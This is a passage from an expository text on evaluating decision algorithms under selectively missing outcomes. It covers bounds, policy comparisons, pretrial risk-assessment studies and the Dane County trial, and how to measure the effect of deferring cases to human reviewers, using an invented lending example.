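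- An ordinary model's AUROC was 0.637 under ignorability. With a maximum ratio of 1.5, it could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.
- The model's prediction error was 24.2% larger for applicants with below-median incomes. That gap remained for any maximum ratio below 1.69.
- Differences in AUROC between the income groups were small from the start, and the ranges for the two groups overlapped almost completely at a maximum ratio of 1.25.

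The third result is the most useful to someone checking the model for unfairness, because it still holds under a fairly large departure from ignorability. However, the minimum ratio of 1 is questionable at this bank. An application may be unfunded because the applicant declined the loan, perhaps for a better offer elsewhere. Applicants with better offers may be safer than those who accepted, so the true ratio for some groups could be below 1.

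### Comparing two policies directly

An evaluator can often bound the difference in performance between two policies more tightly than the performance of either one. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that cases both policies decline add nothing to the difference, even though their outcomes are unknown.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether the rule "approve band A, decline band B" would make more correct decisions than the officers did. A correct decision is approving someone who would repay or declining someone who would default. If we assume nothing about the missing outcomes, the officers made between 593 and 953 correct decisions, and the rule would make between 533 and 893. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the rule could make from 420 fewer correct decisions to 300 more.

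Comparing the two policies group by group gives a much narrower range:

| Group | Officers | Rule | Change in correct decisions under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band A, 540 applicants | Approve | Approve | 0 |
| Band A, 60 applicants | Decline | Approve | −60 to +60 |
| Band B, 100 applicants | Approve | Decline | −60 |
| Band B, 300 applicants | Decline | Decline | 0 |
| Total | | | −120 to 0 |

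Most of the missing outcomes belong to the 300 applicants whom both policies decline, and these don't affect the difference in accuracy between the policies. In band B, the rule would turn away 80 people who repaid and 20 who defaulted, a net loss of 60 correct decisions. Even if all 60 declined applicants in band A would have repaid, the rule would only match the officers. The lender can therefore conclude, without any assumption about declined applicants, that the rule is no more accurate than the officers. The rule would actually make 12 fewer correct decisions.

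The conclusion applies only to accuracy, which counts a lost customer and a default as equally bad. Under the lender's payoffs, the rule is worth more than full review (468 versus 432) because the officers' approvals in band B earn only 12 after review costs.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that the improvement grows with the uncertainty about the cases both policies decline, and with the weight of those cases in the measure. There is no improvement for measures that don't depend on those cases, such as the share of approved applicants who repay.

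One illustration of the method uses about 48,000 patient records from a programme for people at high risk of poor health. Under the existing policy, doctors decided whom to enrol with the help of a risk score. The alternative was to enrol patients on the score alone. The policies were compared on the share of correct decisions among the patients each would leave out. Under the same marginal sensitivity assumption, subtracting the policies' separate ranges gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. Comparing the policies directly showed that the score alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65.

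This is good evidence that the method can change what an evaluator can conclude. It is weaker evidence about the programme itself, because the records were a synthetic version of the real data and the result depends on the assumed limit on unrecorded information. In small samples, the separate ranges contained the true difference more often because they were wider.

Guerdan and colleagues assume that the new policy uses only recorded features. A deferral policy breaks that assumption for deferred cases because the humans who decide them can also use unrecorded information. If the same officers would decide those cases as they did before, the cases also cancel out of the comparison between the old and new policies, leaving only the automated cases. If officers decide differently once they see only the harder cases, the deferred cases no longer fully cancel.

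### Improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

In their work on algorithmic frontiers, Liu and colleagues ask whether a given algorithm could be replaced by one that is at least as accurate for each of two groups and at least as fair, and better in one of these respects. A regulator might ask this when looking for a less discriminatory alternative to an existing model. Under ignorability and overlap, Liu and colleagues can test whether the given algorithm is already on the frontier of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness.

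Without ignorability, their results cover a yes-or-no outcome, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates between the groups. They show that an evaluator needs to check only one set of missing outcomes, in which the existing algorithm is right about every unlabelled case. If an alternative is better even then, a single algorithm improves accuracy for both groups without widening the gap in approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

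The invented lender shows how demanding this test is, even leaving fairness aside. Suppose an algorithm declined everyone in band A. Even on the assumption most favourable to it, that all 60 applicants the officers declined would have defaulted, the band would have 87 defaults. But 513 approved applicants repaid, so approving everyone in the band is certain to be more accurate. In band B, the 300 declined applicants make up three-quarters of the band, and they might all have repaid or all have defaulted. Their missing outcomes could outweigh the recorded ones in either direction, so neither an algorithm that approves everyone nor one that declines everyone can be ruled out.

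Liu and colleagues also describe every combination of accuracy and fairness that could be on the frontier for some possible values of the missing outcomes. Different combinations may require different values, so a regulator can't assume that all of them are available to choose from.

Even with no restrictions on the selection process, the method requires some labelled cases with each outcome for every combination of recorded features, so it excludes kinds of case that humans always reject. It also evaluates algorithms that use only recorded features, so it can't establish whether a human who knows more is doing better. Liu and colleagues have not yet completed the statistical procedure for applying the test to a finite sample without assuming ignorability.

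### What to do when the range includes both answers

Critics object, with some justification, that bounds wide enough to be credible are often too wide to settle anything. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals tend to be uninformative without further assumptions. For the lender, worst-case bounds on the gain from automating band B run from −892 to +308, and even those for band A run from −168 to +72.

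But a single estimate would not remove this uncertainty. The +68 for band B looks precise only because it assumes that the interviews were worthless. The lender also doesn't need a precise estimate to decide. It only needs to know whether the gain is positive, so a range entirely on one side of zero is enough, however wide. In New York, the simulated model still reduced crime when Kleinberg and colleagues assumed the worst about every defendant it released whom a judge had detained.

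When the range includes zero, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy suggest choosing the decision rule with the best worst-case value. With a ratio between 1 and 2, automatic approval of band B is worth between −160 and +80, while review is worth 12, so the lender should keep the officers. Comparing possible regrets leads to the same choice, because wrongly automating could cost the lender 172, while wrongly keeping review could cost it 68.

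This caution tends to favour existing practice, because the lender has records of what review earns but can only set limits on what the alternative would earn. It can also perpetuate itself, because a lender that keeps declining most of band B will have the same gap in its records next year, and any limits it uses when retraining its model will be just as wide. New outcomes would narrow those limits. Because the reversal point is 77 defaults among the 300 declined applicants, the lender needs only good evidence that the number would be higher or lower than that, not the exact default rate.

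## Later pretrial studies and the Dane County trial

The New York simulation estimated the average gain from replacing the city's judges with an algorithm. A court would also want to know which judges make mistakes, whether the algorithm treats Black and white defendants alike, and what happens when a judge sees the algorithm's advice but still makes the decision. Economists have studied these questions with court records from New York and another large city, and researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial.

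### Whether unrecorded information could explain a judge's decisions

A judge who releases a defendant with a bad record may have learned something reassuring in court, or may dislike jailing people. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether such explanations can account for a judge's decisions.

Suppose a judge predicts risk accurately and has a consistent view of how bad each kind of error is. She will then detain people whose risk is above some cut-off and release the rest. If the same cut-off applies to two groups of defendants, the people she releases from one group can't be riskier on average than the people she detains from the other. This is true whether the cut-off is high or low, and whatever information she uses to judge risk.

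In an invented example, a judge hears the cases of 200 people facing the same charge:

| | Missed court before | Never missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 50 | 80 |
| Released and failed to appear | 25 (50%) | 8 (10%) |
| Detained | 50 | 20 |

These odd-looking decisions would make sense if all 20 detainees in the right-hand column had been certain to miss court. A more lenient judge's records can rule that out if the court assigns cases at random. Suppose she released 95 of 100 comparable defendants who had never missed court before, and 11 of them missed it this time. Even if the five she detained would also have missed court, the total would be 16 in 100. At that rate, at most 16 of the first judge's 100 defendants would have missed court. Eight of those were among the people he released, so at most eight of his 20 detainees, or 40%, would have done so.

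He therefore released people with an average risk of 50% while detaining people with an average risk of 40% or less. Unless sampling error explains the difference, nothing he saw in court could justify both choices.

The argument fails if the judge had a reason unrelated to risk for being more lenient towards people who had missed court before. An analyst must therefore specify which characteristics might affect a judge's preferences, and compare only defendants who share them. The analyst must also measure the outcome the judge was trying to prevent.

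Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about misconduct risk, given defendants' recorded characteristics. The 2022 draft gives the same share, although The Jerusalem Post reported 32% when it covered the published article. The 20% is a minimum because a judge can make systematic mistakes and still pass the test. In the example, the first judge would have passed if the lenient judge's records had been unavailable.

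Rambachan also estimates that an algorithm would make better decisions than judges in the cases where judges make these mistakes. This supports automating those decisions, but it doesn't imply that a court should automate the rest.

### Estimating misconduct if a court released everyone

Bounds on the missing outcomes can be wide, so some researchers estimate a single figure by extending the trend across judges. Suppose three judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases:

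| Judge | Released | Misconduct among the released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 140 (20%) |
| Middle | 800 | 184 (23%) |
| Lenient | 900 | 234 (26%) |
| Extrapolation | 1,000 | 290 (29%) |

The misconduct rate rises by three percentage points for each extra 100 people released, so linear extrapolation gives a rate of 29% if the court releases everyone. This implies that 56 of the 100 people the lenient judge detained would have committed misconduct. Without the extrapolation, her records would show only that the rate is between 23.4% and 33.4%.

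The method doesn't require monotonicity, so a strict judge need not detain everyone a lenient judge would detain. The judges can also differ in skill, which doesn't matter at a release rate of 100% because nobody is detained. But differences in skill at lower release rates can still distort the line. If the more lenient judges were also better at spotting risk, the three rates might be 20%, 21.5% and 23%. The line would then reach only 24.5% at full release, even though the true rate was 29%.

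The estimate is more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because the extrapolation to a 100% release rate is shorter. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, report that some New York judges release 85% or more of defendants. The trend could still change direction undetected over the remaining gap of up to 15 percentage points.

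### Racial disparities in algorithms trained on released defendants

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied the method to 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. It counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. It estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Among the defendants judges did release, the rates were 27% and 34%.

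Arnold and colleagues trained a model on released defendants without using race as an input, and set its cut-off to recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the same share that judges released. The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in risk, so they also compared white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. The gap was still 7.9 points.

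The comparison needs only two unknown figures for each race: the share of defendants who would commit misconduct, and the share who would commit misconduct and whom the model would release. It doesn't require knowing how each detained defendant would have behaved. Arnold and colleagues extrapolated both figures from the judges' records. The second share was 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing the second share by the first shows that the model would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49% of the Black defendants who would.

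Most of the disparity is therefore among defendants who would commit misconduct. Among those who would not, the racial difference was not statistically significant, so an auditor who checked the model only on that group could miss the disparity.

Selective labels had a modest effect on this result. When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants, the measured disparity was 1.2 points smaller, a barely significant difference. Judges' decisions also produced disparities. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes about two-thirds of the white–Black gap in New York release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same misconduct risk.

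#### Removing the disparity

The 2024 paper explains how a model that omits race can still produce a disparity. Suppose that Black defendants have 0.2 more prior convictions on average than white defendants who would behave the same way, perhaps because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly in the past. If the model adds five points of risk for each conviction, Black defendants will score one point higher on average for the same future behaviour. For a model that adds up its inputs in this way, the total disparity is:

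Disparity = Σ (gap in input k between the groups, at equal misconduct potential) × (weight on input k)

The remedy is to subtract the gap from each input before training the model. In the example, the analyst would reduce every Black defendant's conviction count by 0.2. Measuring the gaps requires the missing outcomes of detained defendants, which Arnold and colleagues again estimated by extrapolating across judges.

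The models used 12 inputs, including prior convictions and details of the current charge. An ordinary model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted model removed the difference and reduced the average squared prediction error by 12.1%.

The researchers describe this as a "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy and the reduction in disparity have different causes. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the error by about 12.5% and left the disparity almost unchanged. Adjusting the inputs then removed the disparity and slightly reduced the accuracy gain. The accuracy figures come from the same extrapolation that the researchers used to build the model, so they are not an independent check. If the extrapolation is wrong, both the model and its measured error will be wrong.

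New arrests reflect policing as well as behaviour, but results were similar when the researchers used only missed court dates.

Either model might also be unlawful for a court to use, the ordinary one because of its unequal effects and the adjusted one because it uses race explicitly. Arnold and colleagues say the legal standing of their method is unclear.

### Judges who override a recommendation

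*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a court where judges already saw an algorithm's recommendations. The study used 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm assigned points for a defendant's age, record and charges, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16%. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

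A judge may agree with the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk but override it because she wants to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how often the 80% with the lowest risk scores would commit misconduct.

Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so part of the answer was missing. The researchers estimated it in three steps:

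1. Take only the defendants with scores at or below a cut-off.
2. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, and extend the trend to 100%. This gives the misconduct rate if the court released everyone below the cut-off.
3. Repeat the calculation for other cut-offs and join the results with straight lines, to get an estimate for every judge's release rate.

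The extrapolation is shorter here than in New York because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants. It gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing (just over 80% of the total) and 14.7% for all defendants. A judge who released about 80% of defendants would therefore do worse than the algorithm if more than about 13.8% of those she released committed misconduct, and worse than releasing people at random if more than 14.7% did.

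After allowing for chance variation in judges' results, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than random release, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

#### How far to trust the 90%

The result depends heavily on the comparison between judges. Without using random assignment or making any assumption about detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the researchers reached a similar result without the full extrapolation. They extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, used bounds for everyone beyond that point, and found that at least 87% of judges did worse. The finding also held when they counted only missed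 court dates, only new arrests or only violent new arrests.

The comparison with random release is less secure. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants is 14.7%, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Another version of the extrapolation puts the overall rate at 13.5%, which implies a rate of about 2% for the detained group. It is hard to believe that judges were so consistently wrong about whom to detain, so the extrapolated line may be somewhat too low at a 100% release rate.

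Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released people from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would be free, misconduct would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants.

#### What distinguished the better judges

Differences between judges persisted. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to identify the best 10% reliably. The researchers split judges into two groups and classed a judge as "high-skill" if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the high-skill group could include many judges who were probably no better than the algorithm.

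High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated its inputs similarly, but they used other information differently. Most of that information was in a written report, because judges in this court usually decided before the hearing. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more lenient when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though such factors predicted misconduct.

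Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

Angelova and colleagues looked for characteristics that could identify better judges in advance. Experience, gender, political affiliation and legal training did not help. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with this many characteristics tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

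### The Dane County trial

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges saw the algorithm's advice in every case, so the records can't show how they would have decided without it. Researchers can find this out by running a trial that withholds the advice at random.

The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Courts usually give the PSA to the judge at a defendant's first appearance, when the judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. The trial randomized whether the judge received the PSA in each case, and the judge made the decision either way.

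Imai and colleagues analysed the trial's preliminary data in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They found that providing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. They found suggestive evidence that it led to less harsh decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky. It had little effect on racial differences in decisions.

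Random assignment is enough to support the finding about decisions, but it cannot show by itself whether the PSA changed decisions for the right people, because the trial randomised the advice and not release. For example, Imai and colleagues wanted to know whether the judge became stricter with people whose crimes a stricter decision would have prevented. Nobody can observe which defendants those are, so the researchers assumed ignorability to estimate the effects on them, then checked how much the results changed when that assumption failed.

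#### Comparing decisions with and without advice

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) gives a way to measure the effect on accuracy without assuming ignorability. The example of the invented lender can show how it works.

Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications and assigns half of them at random to officers who see a risk score. The officers without the score make the same decisions as before:

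| | Without score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Approved and defaulted | 47 | 46 | −1 |
| Approved and repaid | 593 | 614 | +21 |
| Declined but would have repaid | Not observed | Not observed | −21 |
| Total errors | Not observed | Not observed | −22 |

The lender doesn't know how many applicants in each half would repay if approved, but because it assigned them at random, the number should be the same in both halves, apart from chance. If the officers with the score approve 21 more applicants who would repay, they must wrongly decline 21 fewer. They also have one fewer default, so they make 22 fewer errors in total. In the example, 827 applicants in each half would repay and the number wrongly declined falls from 234 to 213, but the lender can calculate the change without knowing those totals.

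The score must affect repayment only through the officer's decision. If officers also used it to set the interest rate, the two halves would no longer have the same number of good borrowers. Officers must also decide the no-score cases as they would if the score didn't exist. If they apply what they learn from the score to those cases too, the trial will understate the score's effect.

The same trial provides less evidence about how the score would perform alone. The score would approve some people whom the officers declined, and those people's outcomes are missing in both halves of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore use bounds to compare the score alone with the officers.

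In the Dane County trial, judges decided whether to require cash bail or release someone on a promise to return. The analysis found that the PSA's recommendations did not make these decisions more accurate, and that following the recommendations automatically would have made the decisions less accurate.

### Why replacing judges and advising them give different results

The simulations in New York and the mid-Atlantic city suggest that an algorithm could do much better than most judges. In Dane County, giving the judge an algorithm's advice changed little. These findings are compatible because advice can improve a decision only if it changes what the judge decides.

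Suppose a judge and an algorithm disagree about 100 defendants, and the algorithm is right about 60 of them. The effect of showing the judge its advice depends on when she follows it:

| Judge's response to the advice | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes her mind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it in 30 cases, chosen at random | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Follows it in 30 cases, mostly where it is right | 27 | 3 | 24 |
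| Follows it in 30 cases, mostly where it is wrong | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Always follows it (replacement) | 60 | 40 | 20 |

A simulation of replacement estimates only the last row. Advice can improve decisions more than replacement if the judge knows when to reject it, and can make them worse if she doesn't. Angelova and colleagues found both kinds of judge in one court, but far more who didn't know when to reject the advice.

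Advice can also affect how lenient a judge is, an effect that a simulation at a fixed release rate leaves out. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge, who might, for example, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm had recommended.

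Laboratory experiments can't easily fill this gap. *Man and machine* (2026) describes studies that give participants the same facts about a defendant that the algorithm gets and pay them for accurate predictions. This design compares them fairly on X, the recorded facts, but removes U, the unrecorded information that might justify keeping a judge.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | How it handles missing outcomes | Main finding |
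|---|---|---|---|
| Rambachan, New York | People a judge releases and people the same judge detains | Bounds from other judges' records | At least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes |
| Arnold and colleagues, New York | Recommendations for white and Black defendants with equal misconduct potential | Extrapolation to 100% release | 7.9-point disparity |
| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic city | Advised judges and the algorithm alone | Extrapolation at each score cut-off | 90% of judges do worse |
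| Imai and colleagues, Dane County | Judge with and without the PSA | Not needed for the effect on decisions | Little overall effect |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, Dane County | Judge alone, judge with PSA, PSA alone | Random assignment, with bounds for PSA alone | Advice doesn't help, and PSA alone does worse |

The 20% and the 90% measure different things. A judge counts towards the 20% in Rambachan's test only if no unrecorded information and no consistent preference, within the stated limits, could explain the decisions. The 90% includes any judge with a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm. A judge can therefore do worse than the algorithm without making a mistake that is provable from the records.

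The results also seem to vary by place. In New York, the extrapolated rates imply that about 59% of the white defendants and 65% of the Black defendants whom judges detained would have committed misconduct, roughly twice the rates among those released. In the mid-Atlantic city, the figure is about 9%, below the rate among released defendants. The studies in both cities counted missed court dates and new arrests, so the definition of misconduct does not explain the difference. New York's judges appear to have been much better at choosing whom to detain, although errors in either extrapolation could account for part of the gap.

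Algorithms alone did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judge in Dane County, and these findings are the hardest to reconcile. The studies involved different tools and courts, but they also compared algorithms with judges in different ways. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so only its ranking of defendants mattered. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including their strictness. Imai and colleagues had already found that those recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is treated as very harmful. The PSA might therefore rank defendants well and still do worse than the judge because it recommends cash bail too often. To find out, an evaluator would have to adjust the PSA's cut-off until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge imposed it, and then compare their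 errors again.

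## Measuring the effect of deferring to a human

The pretrial studies compared judges and algorithms on similar defendants. A deferral policy makes such a comparison harder because, by design, it sends different cases to the model and the human.

Suppose the invented lender's model follows the rule "approve band A, decline band B", and the lender defers band B to its officers. The model makes the right decision on 94.5% of its cases and the officers on 50% of theirs. A manager who compared those two figures might conclude that the officers were doing harm. The full set of figures, which only an invented example can supply, shows otherwise:

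| Right decisions | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 567 of 600 (94.5%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| Officers | 519 of 600 (86.5%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The officers score lower because band B is harder. The effect of deferring band B is the difference within its column, a gain of 15 percentage points.

### When the log contains shadow predictions

A shadow prediction is one that the system logs for a case but does not use to decide it. If the log contains the model's shadow prediction and the true outcome for every deferred case, Palomba and colleagues show that an evaluator can calculate the effect of deferral case by case:

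Effect for case i = 1{human right} − 1{model right}

Each term is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The effect is +1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 if they were both right or both wrong. The average effect over the n₁ deferred cases is:

Average effect on deferred cases = (1/n₁) × Σ [1{human right} − 1{model right}]

In band B, the model declined all 400 applicants. The officers approved 100 of them, of whom 80 repaid and 20 defaulted. Deferring to the officers therefore corrected 80 of the model's decisions and introduced 20 errors, so its average effect on accuracy is (80 − 20)/400, or 15 percentage points.

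Researchers usually report a different number, the accuracy of the whole system minus the accuracy of the model alone. This equals the average effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred. For the lender it is 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, an increase from 70.7% to 76.7%. An auditor who receives only the two accuracies and the share deferred can recover the 15 points by dividing 6 by 0.4.

This calculation needs neither ignorability nor random assignment, because both answers exist for the same case. The human must not see the shadow prediction before deciding, since it could influence the answer. The calculation covers only deferred cases. Without human answers for band A, the lender can't tell from the log whether it should defer some of that band too. To find out, it would have to send a random sample of those cases to human review.

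### When each case has only one answer

When no case has both the model's answer and the human's, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off.

Let K be the score that determines deferral, with a higher K meaning a stronger reason to use a human. The system defers a case when K reaches the threshold κ. Let T be 1 if whoever decided the case was right and 0 otherwise. The effect of deferral at the threshold is:

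Effect at κ = (average of T as K approaches κ from above) − (average of T as K approaches κ from below)

Suppose the threshold is 0.70. The model errs on 12% of cases scoring just below it, and the human errs on 9% of cases scoring just above it. Cases scoring 0.69 and 0.71 should be almost equally difficult, so giving them to the human prevents about three errors per 100.

The three-point gain holds only near the threshold, because both error rates can change with the score:

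| Score | Model's error rate | Human's error rate | Gain from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2% | 6% (not observed) | −4 points |
| 0.70 | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| 0.90 | 30% (not observed) | 12% | 18 points |

If the unobserved figure were 13% instead of 30%, the log would look the same, but deferral would gain only one point at a score of 0.90. The method therefore can't establish the organisation's overall gain from deferral.

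The estimate can help in deciding whether to move the threshold. A positive effect suggests deferring slightly more cases, provided that preventing three errors is worth 100 more reviews. If review is free, the most accurate threshold is usually one where the effect is close to zero. Deferral can therefore be useful even when the estimate is zero, since the human may still be much better than the model on the hardest cases.

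If teams have used different thresholds, an evaluator may be able to estimate the effect of deferring for scores between those thresholds. This requires that the teams have similar human experts and use the same model, and that the model is about as accurate at a given score in each team's cases.

#### Checking the comparison

The method assumes continuity, meaning that accuracy would not jump at the threshold if the model decided the cases on both sides of it, or if the human did. Palomba and colleagues see little reason to expect a jump in the model's accuracy. Human accuracy could jump if people try harder on cases they know the system has deferred. The estimate would then include the effect of that extra effort, making it a poor guide to how the same people would perform without the deferral system.

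Nobody can test continuity directly, but three checks can reveal problems:

- The number of cases should not change sharply at the threshold. A sharp change could mean that people have learned how to push cases over it.
- Features fixed before the decision, such as a patient's age, should be similar on both sides.
- The same calculation at a false threshold, where nothing changes hands, should usually find no effect.

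### Results from seven deferral systems

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral systems on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. They trained each system on 70% of the data, used 10% to set thresholds, and measured effects on the remaining 20%. The table gives the average effect on deferred cases, in percentage points, for the best system on each dataset:

| Dataset | Total cases | Defer every case | Defer about 10% |
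|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50,000 | 8.3 | 40.2 |
| Everyday images | 10,000 | 1.8 | 27.7 |
| Galaxy images | 10,000 | −10.0 | 9.6 |
| Offensive tweets | 25,000 | 3.1 | 29.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 4,400 | 3.9 | 17.9 |

These figures come from the detailed results, and some differ from those in the main text by up to 1.5 points. After correction for the large number of tests, the figures of 1.8, 3.9 and 9.6 are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

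Humans were only slightly better than the model across all the tweets but much better on the one-tenth that the system deferred, which is what a good deferral rule should achieve. The galaxy model was better than a human overall, and Palomba and colleagues found no clear benefit from deferring even the hardest cases.

A large effect can also mean that the model is bad. On the X-rays, one of the other systems had an effect of 88.7 points when it deferred a fifth of cases. Human accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model must have been wrong on at least 88.7% of the deferred images, in a task with only two possible answers. Training a model together with its deferral rule puts little weight on its accuracy in the cases it will defer. An organisation deciding whether to employ reviewers should therefore also compare them with the best model it could use alone.

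The researchers also calculated separate effects for male and female patients. Deferral improved accuracy by up to 26.2 points for men, while the gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that deferral benefits men but not women, but the evidence that it doesn't benefit women is weak. The test set had about 880 images, so a system that deferred a fifth of them deferred only about 175 across both sexes.

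The regression discontinuity worked well on the synthetic data. When the system deferred 80% of cases, deferral reduced accuracy at the threshold by an estimated 35.6 points. When it deferred 40%, deferral increased accuracy there by an estimated 48.5 points. The effect was not significant when the system deferred 50% to 60% of cases, which was also the range where the system was most accurate.

Most estimates from the real datasets were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The galaxy data also failed most of the checks on the number of cases near the threshold, because the deferral scores bunched around one value. An organisation that can log shadow predictions should do so, because a regression discontinuity estimates the effect of deferring only at the threshold and needs more data.

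### When the human's decision hides the outcome

Both methods require the true outcome of every case, which the lender lacks for declined applicants. Palomba and colleagues took their human answers from existing annotations of images and tweets, so they had the correct answer regardless of what the human answered.

Shadow predictions still help, because some of the missing outcomes don't matter:

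| Officer | Model's shadow decision | Outcome | Effect of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Observed | 0 |
| Approves | Declines | Observed | +1 if repaid, −1 if defaulted |
| Declines | Declines | Missing | 0 either way |
| Declines | Approves | Missing | +1 if the applicant would have defaulted, −1 if not |

Only the last row is a problem. If the lender's model would decline all of band B, that row is empty, and the lender can calculate the 15-point gain from its own records. If the model would approve all of band B, the row contains 300 of the 400 cases, and the effect could be from −75 to +75 points. An evaluator should count the cases in which the human declined and the model would have approved before commissioning any study.

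A regression discontinuity can go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose the 12% and 9% in the earlier example were default rates among approved loans, not error rates among all cases. The human could have achieved the lower rate simply by approving fewer people. For example, with 1,000 applicants on each side of the threshold:

| | Just below (model decides) | Just above (human decides) | Change |
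|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 700 | −200 |
| Approved and defaulted | 108 (12%) | 63 (9%) | −45 |
| Approved and repaid | 792 | 637 | −155 |
| Declined but would have repaid | Not observed | Not observed | +155 |
| Total errors | Not observed | Not observed | +110 |

As in Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of the Dane County trial, we can derive the last two changes by assuming that the same number of applicants would repay on each side. Under this assumption, the human makes 11 more errors per 100 applicants, even though the default rate is three points lower.

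This version of the method doesn't need the missing outcomes, but its denominator must include every application, including declined ones. It also requires that the share of applicants who would repay doesn't jump at the threshold.

### Randomising which cases the model answers

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) estimates how accurate a model that can abstain, or give no answer, would have been if forced to answer every case. This estimate would matter to a hospital that might have to rely on the model's withheld answers when no doctor is available.

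They solve this by making abstention partly random, so the model has at least a small chance of answering every kind of case. This is the overlap condition, with "the model answers" in place of "the lender approves". They then use the doubly robust estimator described earlier, with one statistical model for the chance of abstaining and another for the accuracy of the answers.

Ignorability is much easier to defend here than it was for loan officers, because the model decides whether to abstain using only X and perhaps a random number. The evaluation cases must not have been in its training data.

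In one simulation, two models would have been right on 86% and 74% of cases if they had answered all of them. On the cases they did answer, they were right 86% and 81% of the time, so the observed gap was five points instead of the true 12. With 2,000 cases and flexible statistical models, the doubly robust method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true gap 5% of the time, as they should. With simple linear models, they missed it every time because the models of abstention and accuracy were both wrong.

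Palomba and colleagues object that random abstention is impractical and unethical in a deferral system, because an organisation should not choose at random which cases go to a human. The objection is strong if the organisation would act on the model's answer in a dangerous case. But the organisation doesn't need to randomise if it can log the model's prediction without acting on it (a shadow prediction) and still observe the outcome. Randomisation is most useful where a shadow prediction is not enough. For example, to find out how automatic approval would perform in band B, the lender has to approve some applicants whom its officers would have declined.

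### Learning a deferral policy from past human decisions

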